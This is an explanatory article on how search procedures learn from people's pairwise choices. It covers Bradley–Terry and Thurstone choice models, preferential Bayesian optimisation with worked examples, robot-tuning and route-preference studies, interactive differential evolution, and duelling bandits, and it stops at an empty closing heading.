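# Pairwise preference feedback in human-in-the-loop optimisation: how reliable comparisons are and what they can steer

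## How a search can run on choices between two options

Pairwise preference feedback uses a person's choices to guide a computer search. A program shows the person two options, and the person picks the better one. That choice helps determine the next two options, and the process repeats until the person has one good enough to keep. The method suits problems where quality depends on taste or perception, so no instrument can measure it directly.

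Suppose someone wants a holiday photo to look warmer and less flat. The program shows two versions, one brighter and one with more contrast, and the person clicks the one that looks better. The program then shows two more versions, and the process repeats. If brightness and contrast were the only sliders, it would be easier to adjust them by hand, but real retouching software has many more. Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, count 10 to 15 common parameters, and 10 parameters with 10 levels each give ten billion combinations. The sliders also interact. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, mention "shadows (red)" and "highlights (red)", which both alter the reds in a picture but in different ways.

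A candidate is one of the options the program can show. Here it is a setting of the sliders together with the picture it produces, but it could also be a font, a robot's way of walking or a paragraph of text. A search is a procedure for finding a good candidate when there are too many to inspect one by one. The annotator is the person who answers, either a paid worker or, as here, the person who will use the result. Each answer is called a pairwise comparison.

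### The loop

The program starts with no information about the annotator's taste, so it needs an initial scatter of settings. Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018), in *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, used 2D + 1 settings, where D is the number of parameters. That makes five for brightness and contrast, and 25 for a panel of twelve sliders. They were interested in driverless cars, where engineers want a comfortable ride but have no good way to measure comfort.

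After that, every round repeats the same three steps, which are finding the next pair, collecting the preference and updating the model. Each step takes one line of code in Dewancker and colleagues' software.

Koyama and colleagues describe a common way of choosing the pair, which Brochu and colleagues proposed in 2007. One candidate is the best so far. The other is a challenger, the candidate that scores highest on an acquisition function, a formula for how much the search can expect to gain from showing each candidate next. If the challenger wins, it becomes the new best.

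Each answer updates an estimate of how much the annotator would like each setting, including settings nobody has seen yet. The update raises the estimate for the winner and settings close to it, and lowers the estimate for the loser and settings close to it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, usually spreads these changes to neighbouring settings. The search needs this spreading because a few dozen answers directly cover only a tiny fraction of the ten billion pictures.

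The loop can't detect when it has found the best picture, so the annotator or a fixed budget has to end it. The interfaces that Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested on image colours and text summaries in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* have a button marked "I'm satisfied". People tend to reach that point fairly soon. In the photo study of Li and colleagues, participants needed 9.54 rounds on average to get the look they wanted, and 5.86 when the program could draw on earlier users who had wanted the same look. Those participants chose from a gallery, so each round gave more information than a single pair would. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that they had found the best of ten billion pictures.

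A simulated annotator makes it easier to check whether the search finds the true best option. Dewancker and colleagues replaced the person with a program that compared two values of a known function and declared a tie when they were nearly equal. Picking challengers by expected improvement beat picking them at random on all the functions they tried. This is good evidence that the search procedure works when the annotator never contradicts an earlier answer.

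### Why people compare instead of writing a formula

An ordinary optimiser needs a reward function, a formula or program written in advance that scores outcomes. For a delivery route, the score might be minutes on the road. A computer can then score thousands of candidates without human input. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the formula would be for a robot that helps around the house, and point out that success is hard to define and measure in many applications.

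Adjusting a photograph presents the same difficulty on a small scale. Koyama and colleagues describe a "goodness function" that maps each slider setting to how much the user values the result. Nobody can write this function down, because it depends on the user's preferences, and even the user usually doesn't know its shape before trying different settings. People can often recognise the better picture even when they can say little about what makes it better.

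Koyama and colleagues argue that a mark out of ten, an alternative to a comparison, is reliable only if the person can imagine the other pictures the sliders could produce, which a beginner can't. The person's scale may also drift during the session, or the first few pictures may anchor it. A comparison avoids much of this because both pictures are on the screen. They expect drift and anchoring to do little harm to comparisons, but they did not measure this.

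The drawback is that each answer carries at most one bit of information, and people are slow. Koyama and colleagues remark that no user will sit through 10,000 judgements, though a computer can easily evaluate a formula that many times. So the program has to use each answer well, and for that it needs a theory of how answers relate to what the person values.

### From choices to numbers

The theory begins with utility, an unobserved number that stands for how much a person values a candidate. The size of the difference between two utilities is the preference strength. A person shown the same pair again will sometimes choose the other candidate, and this happens more often when the two utilities are close. If people always chose the candidate with the higher utility, each answer would give only the sign of the difference.

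The Bradley–Terry model turns that observation into a formula. Write uA and uB for the utilities of candidates A and B. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

The chance of choosing A is one half when the two utilities are equal, and it approaches one as A's utility increases relative to B's. The rule is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Bradley and Terry had independently rediscovered what Ernst Zermelo worked out for chess in the 1920s.

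A psychologist had by then reached nearly the same place from another direction. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with the fact that one observer gives different answers about the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions. He explained it by supposing that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). The observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, every specimen fluctuates by the same standard deviation σ, and the fluctuations of the two specimens have nothing to do with each other. The difference between two such impressions has standard deviation σ√2, so

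P(A over B) = Φ((uA − uB) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Thurstone ran the formula backwards, from choices to values. If an observer prefers A in 76 of 100 trials, the matching z is about 0.71. Multiplying by √2 puts the two specimens 1.0 unit apart, with σ as the unit.

The Bradley–Terry model can be interpreted in a similar way. If each candidate's score gets its own random fluctuation from a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a lopsided bell curve, and the higher total wins, the probability of winning follows the logistic formula exactly. The table compares the two models, with the standard deviation of Thurstone's difference (σ√2) set to 1.7 so that the curves nearly coincide.

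| Utility gap, uA − uB | Chance of choosing A, Bradley–Terry | Chance of choosing A, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to real data. The table shows why, since the models differ only at the extremes. At a gap of 5, the worse candidate wins about one time in 150 under Bradley–Terry and one in 600 under Thurstone, and it would take many answers to tell those rates apart.

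The program fits either model by finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If an annotator compares A and B ten times and picks A seven times, the best Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap in utility is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. But the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.2, so ten answers are not enough to tell which candidate the person prefers.

### What comparisons can reveal about utility

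The formulas depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility changes no choice probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions for fixing it, such as making the utilities sum to zero. This means comparisons can rank a set of pictures without showing whether the annotator likes any of them.

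The size of the unit of utility is also arbitrary. If the formula includes a sensitivity α, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends on α(uA − uB), then doubling every utility while halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a short proof of this for choices among any number of options. An annotator with strong preferences and erratic judgement can therefore produce the same data as one with mild preferences and consistent judgement. The standard formula sets α to 1, which makes one unit of utility the gap at which a person picks the better candidate 73% of the time. Thurstone did the equivalent when he took σ as his unit. Both models measure utility relative to the noise in a person's choices, so a gap of 2 need not mean an equally strong preference for two different annotators.

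Strength of preference shows up only in how often people contradict themselves, so a perfectly consistent annotator reveals the order of the candidates but no finite distances between them. If A beats everything every time, the best-fitting utility for A is infinite. Large finite gaps are also hard to measure, because widening the gap from 2.9 to 4.6 raises the win rate only from 95% to 99%.

A single answer shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These answers don't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a strong preference for a good result over a mediocre one might justify risking a disaster, while a slight preference may not. Knowing the strength also helps predict answers to comparisons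 nobody has asked about. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, they should prefer B to C.

The Bradley–Terry model can calculate exact odds for two options that were never compared directly, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the annotator picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, the model gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 86%. This only works if a chain of comparisons connects the options. If an annotator compares warm versions of a photo only with other warm versions, and cool versions only with other cool ones, the data produce two separate scales that can't be joined.

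### What the models take for granted

In both models, the annotator has one fixed utility for each candidate. Koyama and colleagues state explicitly that the goodness function in their method does not change over time, and they set aside "exploratory design", where people work out what they want as they go. Ou and colleagues doubt that exploratory design can be kept separate in practice, since a person may change objective partway through. They add that people sometimes have no preference, so their interfaces include an "I don't know" option. When answers come from many people, the assumption becomes that the whole group shares one utility. Thurstone thought this safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen did not split the group.

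A fixed utility also cannot reproduce a true cycle, in which a person tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single cycle in the records is weak evidence of a true one, because three candidates of equal utility will produce one a quarter of the time by chance. Fang and colleagues count how many parameters the restriction saves. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but Bradley–Terry describes them all with nine numbers.

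The errors also have to be independent. The program multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, so it treats ten answers as ten pieces of evidence. If the annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it nine times to be consistent, the ten answers are only one piece of evidence. Thurstone also worried about dependence within a single pair. A generous mood makes the judge rate both specimens higher, and a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought the second effect was slight for complicated things like handwriting and left the matter to later experiments.

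The last assumption is that the noise depends only on the utility gap. The chance of picking A should be the same whether A is on the left or the right, whether the choice comes in the first minute or the fortieth, and however hard the two candidates are to take in. Thurstone doubted this. He noted that an ambiguous specimen makes a more variable impression than a clear one, and he recommended assuming equal noise only for rough measurement. Most preference-based searches assume it anyway. Ou and colleagues observe that modellers often treat a reversed answer as a noisy observation without looking closely at why the person reversed it. The resulting models don't distinguish between a change of mind, a click made out of tiredness and a real toss-up.

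## Learning a person's preferences while choosing the next pair to show

Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps a probability distribution over the utility of every candidate. It is called Bayesian because it updates this distribution after each answer. The program starts with a prior, the distribution before any answers, and combines it with the probability of each answer to get a posterior, the distribution afterwards. It uses the latest posterior to choose which two candidates to show next. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its name, although Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown in 2005 how to learn utilities from comparisons this way.

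### The prior

Before the first answer, the program has no data favouring any candidate, so it gives every utility the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). These numbers are conventions, since comparisons don't determine the zero point or unit of utility.

A Gaussian process adds the assumption that similar candidates have similar utilities. For a single slider, a common formula for the correlation between two utilities is

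correlation = exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²)).

The distance is the number of points between the two settings. The lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly a person's taste can change along the slider. On a brightness slider that runs from −100 to +100 with a lengthscale of 15, settings 10 points apart have a correlation of 0.80, settings 30 points apart have 0.14, and settings 60 points apart have practically zero. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) gives each parameter its own lengthscale and estimates it from the answers. A slider the annotator doesn't care about should end up with a long lengthscale, so the search can mostly ignore that slider.

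### One answer, worked by hand

Suppose the program shows the photo at brightness +40 (candidate A) and at −20 (candidate B), and the annotator picks A. The settings are 60 points apart, so the program initially treats their utilities as independent N(0,1) variables. Most programs use Thurstone's Case V to model the probability of a choice. Here, the noise in the annotator's impression of each photo has standard deviation 1.

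The gap in utility, uA − uB, begins with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The noise in the two impressions adds another 2, so the gap between the impressions has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. A's win shows that this gap was positive. The positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 2 has an average of 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.60. Utility accounts for half of the variance, so the program attributes half of the 1.60 to utility and half to noise. The expected utility gap therefore moves from 0 to 0.80. Because A and B started with the same mean and variance, A's expected utility rises by 0.40 and B's falls by 0.40.

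The program now estimates a two-in-three probability that A would win a rematch. Its utility estimates for both photos are still very uncertain. The standard deviation of A's utility has dropped only from 1 to 0.92, whereas it would have dropped to 0.71 if the annotator could have reported that utility as a number with the same noise. As *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out, uncertainty stays high even at the candidates a person has compared, which is one reason these searches need their own acquisition functions.

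The answer also changes the estimate for photos the annotator has never seen. Candidate C, at brightness +50, has a correlation of 0.80 with A and almost none with B, so it rises by 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive the exact rule for any candidate x. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each photo, it reads

change in expected ux = [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(ux, uA − uB) / √(Var(uA − uB) + 2).

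τ is the expected utility gap divided by the same square root, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left. In the example, τ is 0, the first factor is 0.80 and the square root is 2. The covariance is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0.80 for C, which gives the three changes above. A candidate equally similar to A and B has a covariance of zero, so its expected utility doesn't change.

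The calculation gets harder from the second answer on. A win cuts off part of the bell curve and leaves a lopsided posterior, which programs usually approximate with a new bell curve. Laplace's method centres that curve on the most probable utilities, which would put the gap between A and B at 0.72 instead of 0.80. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) compared two other approximations with a slow but accurate simulation. In the paper's illustration, after a second round of answers, expectation propagation made the uncertainty too wide and variational inference made it too narrow. These errors affect which pair comes next because acquisition functions reward uncertainty, so a program that underestimates it may stop trying new options early.

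### Choosing the next pair

An acquisition function can also score whole pairs instead of single challengers. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes one such function, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), as widely used. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, introduced it:

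EUBO(x, x′) = E[max(ux, ux′)].

The score is the utility the annotator can expect from the better of the two candidates. The table shows this score for the brightness example after A's win, with two more untested settings, D at −80 and E at +100.

| Possible next pair | Expected utilities | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.40 and 0 | 0.76 |
| C and D | 0.32 and 0 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.40 and 0.32 | 0.61 |
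| A and B again | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.57 |
| D and E | 0 and 0 | 0.56 |

The pair A and D scores highest, tied with A and E. D might turn out much better than A, and if it is worse, the annotator still has A. A and C have the highest expected utilities, but they tend to be good or bad together, so the better of the two is unlikely to be much better than the other. A person would probably guess that a photo at −80 is too dark to bother with, but the prior doesn't include that knowledge.

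Lin and colleagues justified this score by proving that, if only one question remains and the annotator makes no errors, asking about the pair with the highest EUBO improves the program's final recommendation as much as any other question would. With errors, the guaranteed benefit shrinks by up to 0.43 times the standard deviation of the noise on each candidate. In the example, the benefit of an error-free answer about A and D would be 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36. The noise has standard deviation 1, so the possible loss of 0.43 exceeds that benefit and the theorem guarantees nothing, though EUBO may still pick a good pair.

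Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, applied the score to preferential optimisation and explained why a search should keep showing the current favourite. Measuring the best design again brings no improvement in ordinary optimisation, but in a search based on comparisons, new designs are judged against it. A version of expected improvement borrowed from ordinary optimisation avoids the favourite once its utility is well known, and Astudillo and colleagues proved that this can make the search stall permanently on some problems. With EUBO, the expected shortfall goes to zero under suitable conditions. Brochu's scheme also avoids the problem, because it always includes the current best.

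González and colleagues called each comparison a duel and scored a candidate by its average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Their most successful rule, dueling-Thompson sampling, draws one random version of the annotator's preferences from the posterior and picks the candidate that scores best in that version. It then picks the opponent whose chance of winning is most uncertain. Early in a search, the random versions differ a lot, so the first candidate keeps changing. As answers accumulate, the versions become more alike and the search narrows. The drawback is that their model takes a pair as its input, so twelve sliders become 24 inputs.

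### Exploration, exploitation and easy pairs

All these rules trade exploration (showing candidates the program knows little about) against exploitation (showing candidates that already look good). In tests by González and colleagues, a rule that only explored got worse as parameters were added, because there was more space to cover. Another rule, based on expected improvement, stayed too close to what it had already found. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, varied the balance on a two-parameter problem and found that an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons.

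Comparing a pair with an obvious winner provides little information. Suppose the program's estimate puts A 4 units of utility above another candidate, with as much uncertainty about the gap as at the start. The predicted probability that A wins is then 97.7%. A win would raise A's expected utility by only 0.03. A loss would lower it by about 1.19, but has a predicted probability of only about 1 in 44.

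Comparing photos that are too similar provides even less information. The photos at brightness +40 and +41 have nearly the same utility, so the person is about equally likely to choose either, and the answer moves either estimate by only about 0.001. The program predicts 50% here, just as it did for the first comparison of A and B, so González and colleagues look for pairs where the probability itself is uncertain. For +40 and +41, the probability is already known to be about 50%, and asking won't change that.

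EUBO's formula has no term for errors in the next answer. On one test function, Wu and Gardner found that it tended to place both candidates close to the estimated best setting. Their own rule, the exact knowledge gradient, assumes that answers contain noise. It placed the candidates on either side of the estimated best and used the slope between them. EUBO still finished slightly closer to the true best in a test where the simulated annotator made no mistakes.

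### When to stop

A program could end the search when the expected gain from another answer is too small to justify the annotator's time, but most of these experiments fix the number of comparisons in advance. At the end, Astudillo and colleagues recommend the candidate with the highest expected utility, which the annotator may never have seen.

Producing candidates can take more effort than judging them. Erarslan and colleagues give the example of someone searching for the best avocado toast, who has to make every toast as well as eat it. Their method compares each new candidate with the previous one, so 15 comparisons take 16 toasts instead of 30.

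### Tests with simulated annotators

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated annotators. The table shows how four studies simulated their mistakes.

| Study | Parameters | Comparisons per search | How the simulated annotator errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 200 | More often when the two utilities are close |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 to 7 | 75 | 10% of the time, whatever the gap |
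| Wu and Gardner | 2 to 7 | 108 to 128 | 10% or 30% of the time among the best 1% of candidates |
| Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* | 6 to 102 | 10 per parameter | Bell-curve noise, a tenth as wide as the range of utilities |

The clearest result is that sharing information between neighbouring candidates greatly reduces the number of questions needed. On a two-parameter problem, González and colleagues' method needed 200 pairwise comparisons, while a method that learned about each grid point separately took around 4,000 rounds to nearly converge.

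The ranking of acquisition functions is much less certain. González and colleagues found that dueling-Thompson sampling performed best and Brochu's scheme performed poorly. Astudillo and colleagues found that EUBO beat its rivals on all but one problem, and Wu and Gardner found that the exact knowledge gradient did best on five of six problems when errors were rare. In each case, the winner was the method the researchers were proposing. In *How to Capture Human Preference*, De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) compared nine preferential methods on a simulated robot without proposing one of their own. Most performed about equally well, and EUBO was one of the two most consistent. They repeated each search only three times, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

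Simulations can also give the program information that a person could not. Siivola and colleagues chose the lengthscales and other settings of their model by fitting it to 2,500 error-free measurements of the function to be searched. With a real annotator, the program has to estimate these settings from the same few dozen answers it uses to find the best candidate.

### An expert tunes a robot

De Witte and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot with a human expert, which few studies have done. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that preferential methods were developed mainly outside robotics and control, and that in several hardware experiments people gave numerical scores rather than comparisons.

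The robot arm pushed a square block across a table to a target. Four parameters set how quickly the controller corrected the block's position, its angle and the point of contact. In each duel, the expert watched two pushes and chose the better one. Each search had 15 duels, or 30 pushes. Two duels used random settings, and the program chose the settings for the other 13. De Witte and colleagues ran three searches with each of three acquisition functions. EUBO did best, followed by DuelUCB, which compares the best push so far with a new one that looks promising, and then by EIIG, which combines the chance of improvement with the information gained.

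That ranking depends on a formula the expert wrote to score pushes by time, accuracy and smoothness, and the formula did not match the expert's choices. The first version gave too much weight to speed. The researchers retuned the weights so that the expert's favourite pushes scored best, but the expert still sometimes chose the push with the worse score. The results show that 15 duels can lead to settings an expert is happy with. They are weaker evidence that EUBO is the best way to find them, since the scoring formula was in doubt.

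The researchers then pooled all the expert's answers, fitted one Gaussian process to them and used an ordinary optimiser to search for the settings that the model scored highest. The new settings scored higher than those from the original duels, as expected, because the optimiser was maximising that score. More convincingly, the expert's judgement of the new pushes on the real robot agreed with the learned score.

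The experiment also exposed some practical problems. The searches sometimes got stuck at the limit of one parameter and kept proposing that value. DuelUCB often chose new settings very close to the current best. De Witte and colleagues prefer to judge a method by the number of pushes rather than duels, since each push takes time on the machine.

### CRED designs the pair and the scene

The methods described so far choose from a fixed set of candidates. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also changes the scene in which the candidates appear. If a robot carries coffee across a table and the laptop is far from its path, no comparison of routes will show whether the person minds coffee passing over electronics. Moving the laptop near the robot's path lets a comparison test this preference.

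CRED assumes that a person scores a route by a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and how often it passes over electronics, fruit or other objects. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, draws a varied selection of weight sets from it, and plans the best route for each set. It then compares all pairs of these routes and picks the pair for which the person's choice should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Two routes that are each ideal for a different kind of person make a good question because the choice shows which kind of person is answering. An outer search repeats this process for different arrangements of the scene and keeps the most informative one.

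Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on ten simulated users with different weights. They measured success by the correlation between the true and learned scores, where 1 is perfect. CRED reached 0.98 on the coffee task and passed 0.95 after ten questions. A rival method planned routes from its average estimate of the weights. It levelled off at around 0.6 and stopped producing useful questions after about eight, because it was exploiting what it had already learned.

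They then recruited 25 people, who tried CRED and two rivals with six queries per task. On the tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random routes in random scenes and 0.51 for routes based on the average guess. On a second task, sending a delivery robot through streets, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random routes on the tabletop task.

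Everyone in the study was told to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave the researchers a correct answer to check against, but CRED therefore recovered an assigned goal rather than the participants' own preferences. The assigned tabletop goal was also simple, with most of its weight on avoiding electronics, which may explain why people reached 0.97 in six questions when the simulated users needed ten to pass 0.95.

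Random routes in random scenes did well with simulated users on the delivery task, but people found such pairs harder to judge. They rated the pairs a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease of choosing, against 6 for CRED. This difficulty did not show up in simulation because a simulated user works from the exact features of any route, however strange the route looks.

### Where the method breaks down

The first problem is that the space of candidates grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the search covers the whole space, most comparisons involve candidates far from any good one. Menn and colleagues tried local searches instead. One of their methods, TuRPBO, searches only a region around the current best candidate, widening it after a run of wins and shrinking it after a run of losses. On simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 parameters, it found the best final settings of all the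 methods they tried, but the local searches were less reliable without a good starting point. Tuning the larger robot also took 1,020 comparisons after the starting data, far more than most people would sit through.

Computing power can also limit the search, although a single person is likely to lose patience before the computer runs out of memory. Cercola and colleagues found that their Gaussian-process search ran out of memory after 650 comparisons with ten parameters and was infeasible with 50. They got further with a neural network that estimates uncertainty only in its last layer. The number of comparisons matters as well as the number of parameters, because the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Menn and colleagues managed 640 comparisons with 64 parameters.

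Changing goals are harder to correct for. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, then decides that the photo should look moody and prefers B to A. The program treats both answers as evidence about one fixed utility. The expected gap returns to 0, and its standard deviation falls from 1.41 before any answers to 0.95. The estimate that the photos are about equally good is now more certain, although the annotator clearly prefers B. De Witte and colleagues suspected that their expert's priorities shifted during the searches, but they found no pattern regular enough to model.

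Some mismatches between the actual noise and the noise model do less harm than others. Erarslan and colleagues varied the assumed noise from a quarter to four times its usual size, and the results on seven test functions stayed similar. Lin and colleagues got similar results whether their simulated annotators made errors at a constant 10% rate or made more errors on close pairs.

Forcing a choice between candidates that look the same causes more trouble. Erarslan and colleagues added a "can't tell" answer, which the annotator gives when the perceived difference falls below a threshold the program learns. This lets the program avoid pairs that are too close to judge. In simulations, their method clearly outperformed EUBO when 10% to 20% of answers were "can't tell". They also used it on a real food-extrusion machine, where the taster has to judge each sample while it is still warm. That trial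 showed that the method is workable but did not compare it with other methods.

Even this model leaves out how presentation order and the previous sample affect the next judgement. If the first sample always makes the second seem blander, the errors are all in the same direction, and asking more questions only reduces the program's uncertainty around the wrong answer.

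## Evolving designs and training behaviours from comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimisation estimates the utility of every setting of a few parameters, which becomes impractical with very many parameters or comparisons. Three other methods use pairwise comparisons differently. Interactive evolution keeps a small group of candidates and replaces those that lose to a challenger. Duelling bandit algorithms search a fixed list for the best option. Reward models learn to score outputs that have no parameters to adjust, such as paragraphs of text.

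### Interactive evolution

In interactive evolution, a program makes new candidates by varying and mixing the ones a person prefers. Early versions usually showed the whole group at once, which is awkward for sounds or videos because people have to take them in one at a time. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, proposed a version in which the person only compares pairs of candidates. It adapts differential evolution, an ordinary optimisation method that relies only on which of two candidates is better.

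Suppose the program keeps five photos, each with its own brightness and contrast. In every generation, each photo takes one turn as the parent and meets one challenger. If the parent is (40, 10), meaning brightness +40 and contrast +10, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It picks three other photos at random, say (20, 30), (60, −10) and (−20, 20).
2. It subtracts the third from the second, which gives (80, −30), and multiplies the result by a scaling factor F. With F = 0.2, that leaves (16, −6). Adding this to the first photo gives a mutant at (36, 24).
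3. For each parameter, it takes the mutant's value with probability C, here 0.7, and otherwise keeps the parent's. If only the contrast comes from the mutant, the challenger is (40, 24).
4. The annotator compares (40, 10) with (40, 24), and the winner takes the parent's place in the next generation.

Five photos therefore need five comparisons per generation. The steps get smaller as the photos become more alike, because the program builds each step from the difference between two of them. It keeps no estimate of utility and discards the loser of each comparison, so one careless click can permanently remove a good candidate.

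Takagi and Pallez tested the method on a simulated user whose preferences followed a fixed formula with four peaks and between 3 and 10 parameters. They compared it with three genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from those with the best scores. With a group of 16 candidates, differential evolution became significantly better after about 10 generations on the 3-parameter problem, but only after about 40 generations, or 640 comparisons, on the harder ones. Takagi and Pallez put the practical limit for a real person at 10 to 20 generations, or perhaps 30, because users tire, so most people would have stopped before the advantage appeared on the harder problems.

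The simulation also built its mutants from the best candidate in the group instead of a random one. A person who only compares parents with challengers never identifies the best of the group, so a real session would need extra comparisons to find it. All the convergence results in the paper come from the simulated user, and tests with people were still being planned.

Other researchers have since tried the method on people. *User's favorite scent design using paired comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution* describes a scent-blending system in which the user smells two blends and picks one. In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection*, Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues (2025) used the method to find how people like their headphones tuned. Each candidate had ten parameters, one for the loudness of each frequency band. Twenty-four students each evolved five candidates over eight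 generations, or about 40 comparisons each, with the same F and C as in the photo example. This took about half an hour, including a final round of ratings.

The spread of the candidates fell by just under half, but most of that fall would be expected even if every answer were random. With only five candidates and F = 0.2, the spread shrinks because some candidates leave several near-copies and others disappear. A calculation for random answers puts this fall at about a third over eight generations. Ravizza and colleagues expected inconsistent answers to leave the spread unchanged, and took the fall as a sign that the search was converging.

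A follow-up test with 22 listeners is better evidence. They rated the average evolved tuning 3.74 out of 5, against 3.51 for the starting point. The difference was statistically significant but small. The starting point came from an earlier study of popular tunings, so there may have been little left to improve.

### Using a generator to shrink the search

*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) evolved pictures by changing the inputs of a neural network trained to draw one kind of object, because almost every change to individual pixels would just add noise. The network turned 20 numbers into a picture of a shoe or a face, and most choices of those numbers gave a plausible picture. Users looked at 20 pictures per generation and selected the ones they wanted to keep, rather than comparing pairs.

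Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a target picture, a shoe or a face, over at least ten generations. They usually got close to the shoe but matched only a few features of the face. The face was harder because the target shoe came from the network itself, while the target face could be any public-domain photo or the volunteer's own. The network may have been unable to generate some of those faces, whatever the volunteers selected.

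Newer image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. *Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) lets the user pick two parent pictures and blend the noise that produced them. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 1,000 steps, that noise is about a million random numbers, but the user doesn't have to search through them because the blend gives a picture that resembles both parents. Blending more of the steps keeps the children closer to the parents, so the program can start with varied pictures and narrow down later. Kumada and colleagues tested this on handwritten fives and pictures of sofas, which are much simpler than most things a designer would want to evolve.

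### Duelling bandits

Sometimes the candidates already exist and the program only has to find the best one. A search company might have ten ways of ranking web pages and want to know which its users prefer. Researchers call this a duelling bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each option is an arm, and the program learns by choosing two arms and seeing which wins.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) puts the unknown probabilities that each option beats each other option in a preference matrix, with one row and one column per option. These probabilities are not derived from utilities, so the matrix can describe preference cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

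These methods try to minimise regret, the total shortfall from showing people inferior options during the search. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) defines it relative to the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. If the Condorcet winner beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, A falls short by 0.1 and B by 0.2. Comparing A with B then adds their average, 0.15, to the regret, and showing only the winner adds nothing. Regret makes sense for a search engine, whose users are affected by every experiment, but less sense for photo editing, where the user cares only about the final picture.

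A standard method keeps an upper and a lower bound on each win probability:

wins / n ± √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the pair has met, t is the total number of comparisons so far, and α is a constant slightly above 0.5. Suppose A has won 14 of 20 meetings with B, out of 200 comparisons in total. With α = 0.51, A's chance of beating B could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If A had won 56 of 80, the range would be 52% to 88%, which is just enough to conclude that A is better. The program pairs the option that might beat the most others with the rival most likely to beat it.

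This takes many comparisons because an answer about one pair gives no information about any other. Wang and colleagues let a comparison count as partial evidence about similar pairs, with a weight between 0 and 1. Evidence with a low weight can widen the bounds instead of narrowing them. Their formula implies that the first answer borrowed from a similar pair helps only if its weight is above a threshold, which is 0.41 when the program has one direct answer and nearly 0.5 when it has many.

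Tests of the idea used answers simulated from recorded preferences, including 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 2,000 comparisons, methods that treated every pair separately had less regret than methods that used a Bradley–Terry model to predict choices from the sushi's features. Methods that borrowed information from similar pairs did better still. In another test, with about 100 candidates and only 200 comparisons, the feature-based methods beat the ones that treated pairs separately. A rough model helps when answers are scarce, but its errors matter more once there are enough answers to do without it.

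### When no option beats all the others

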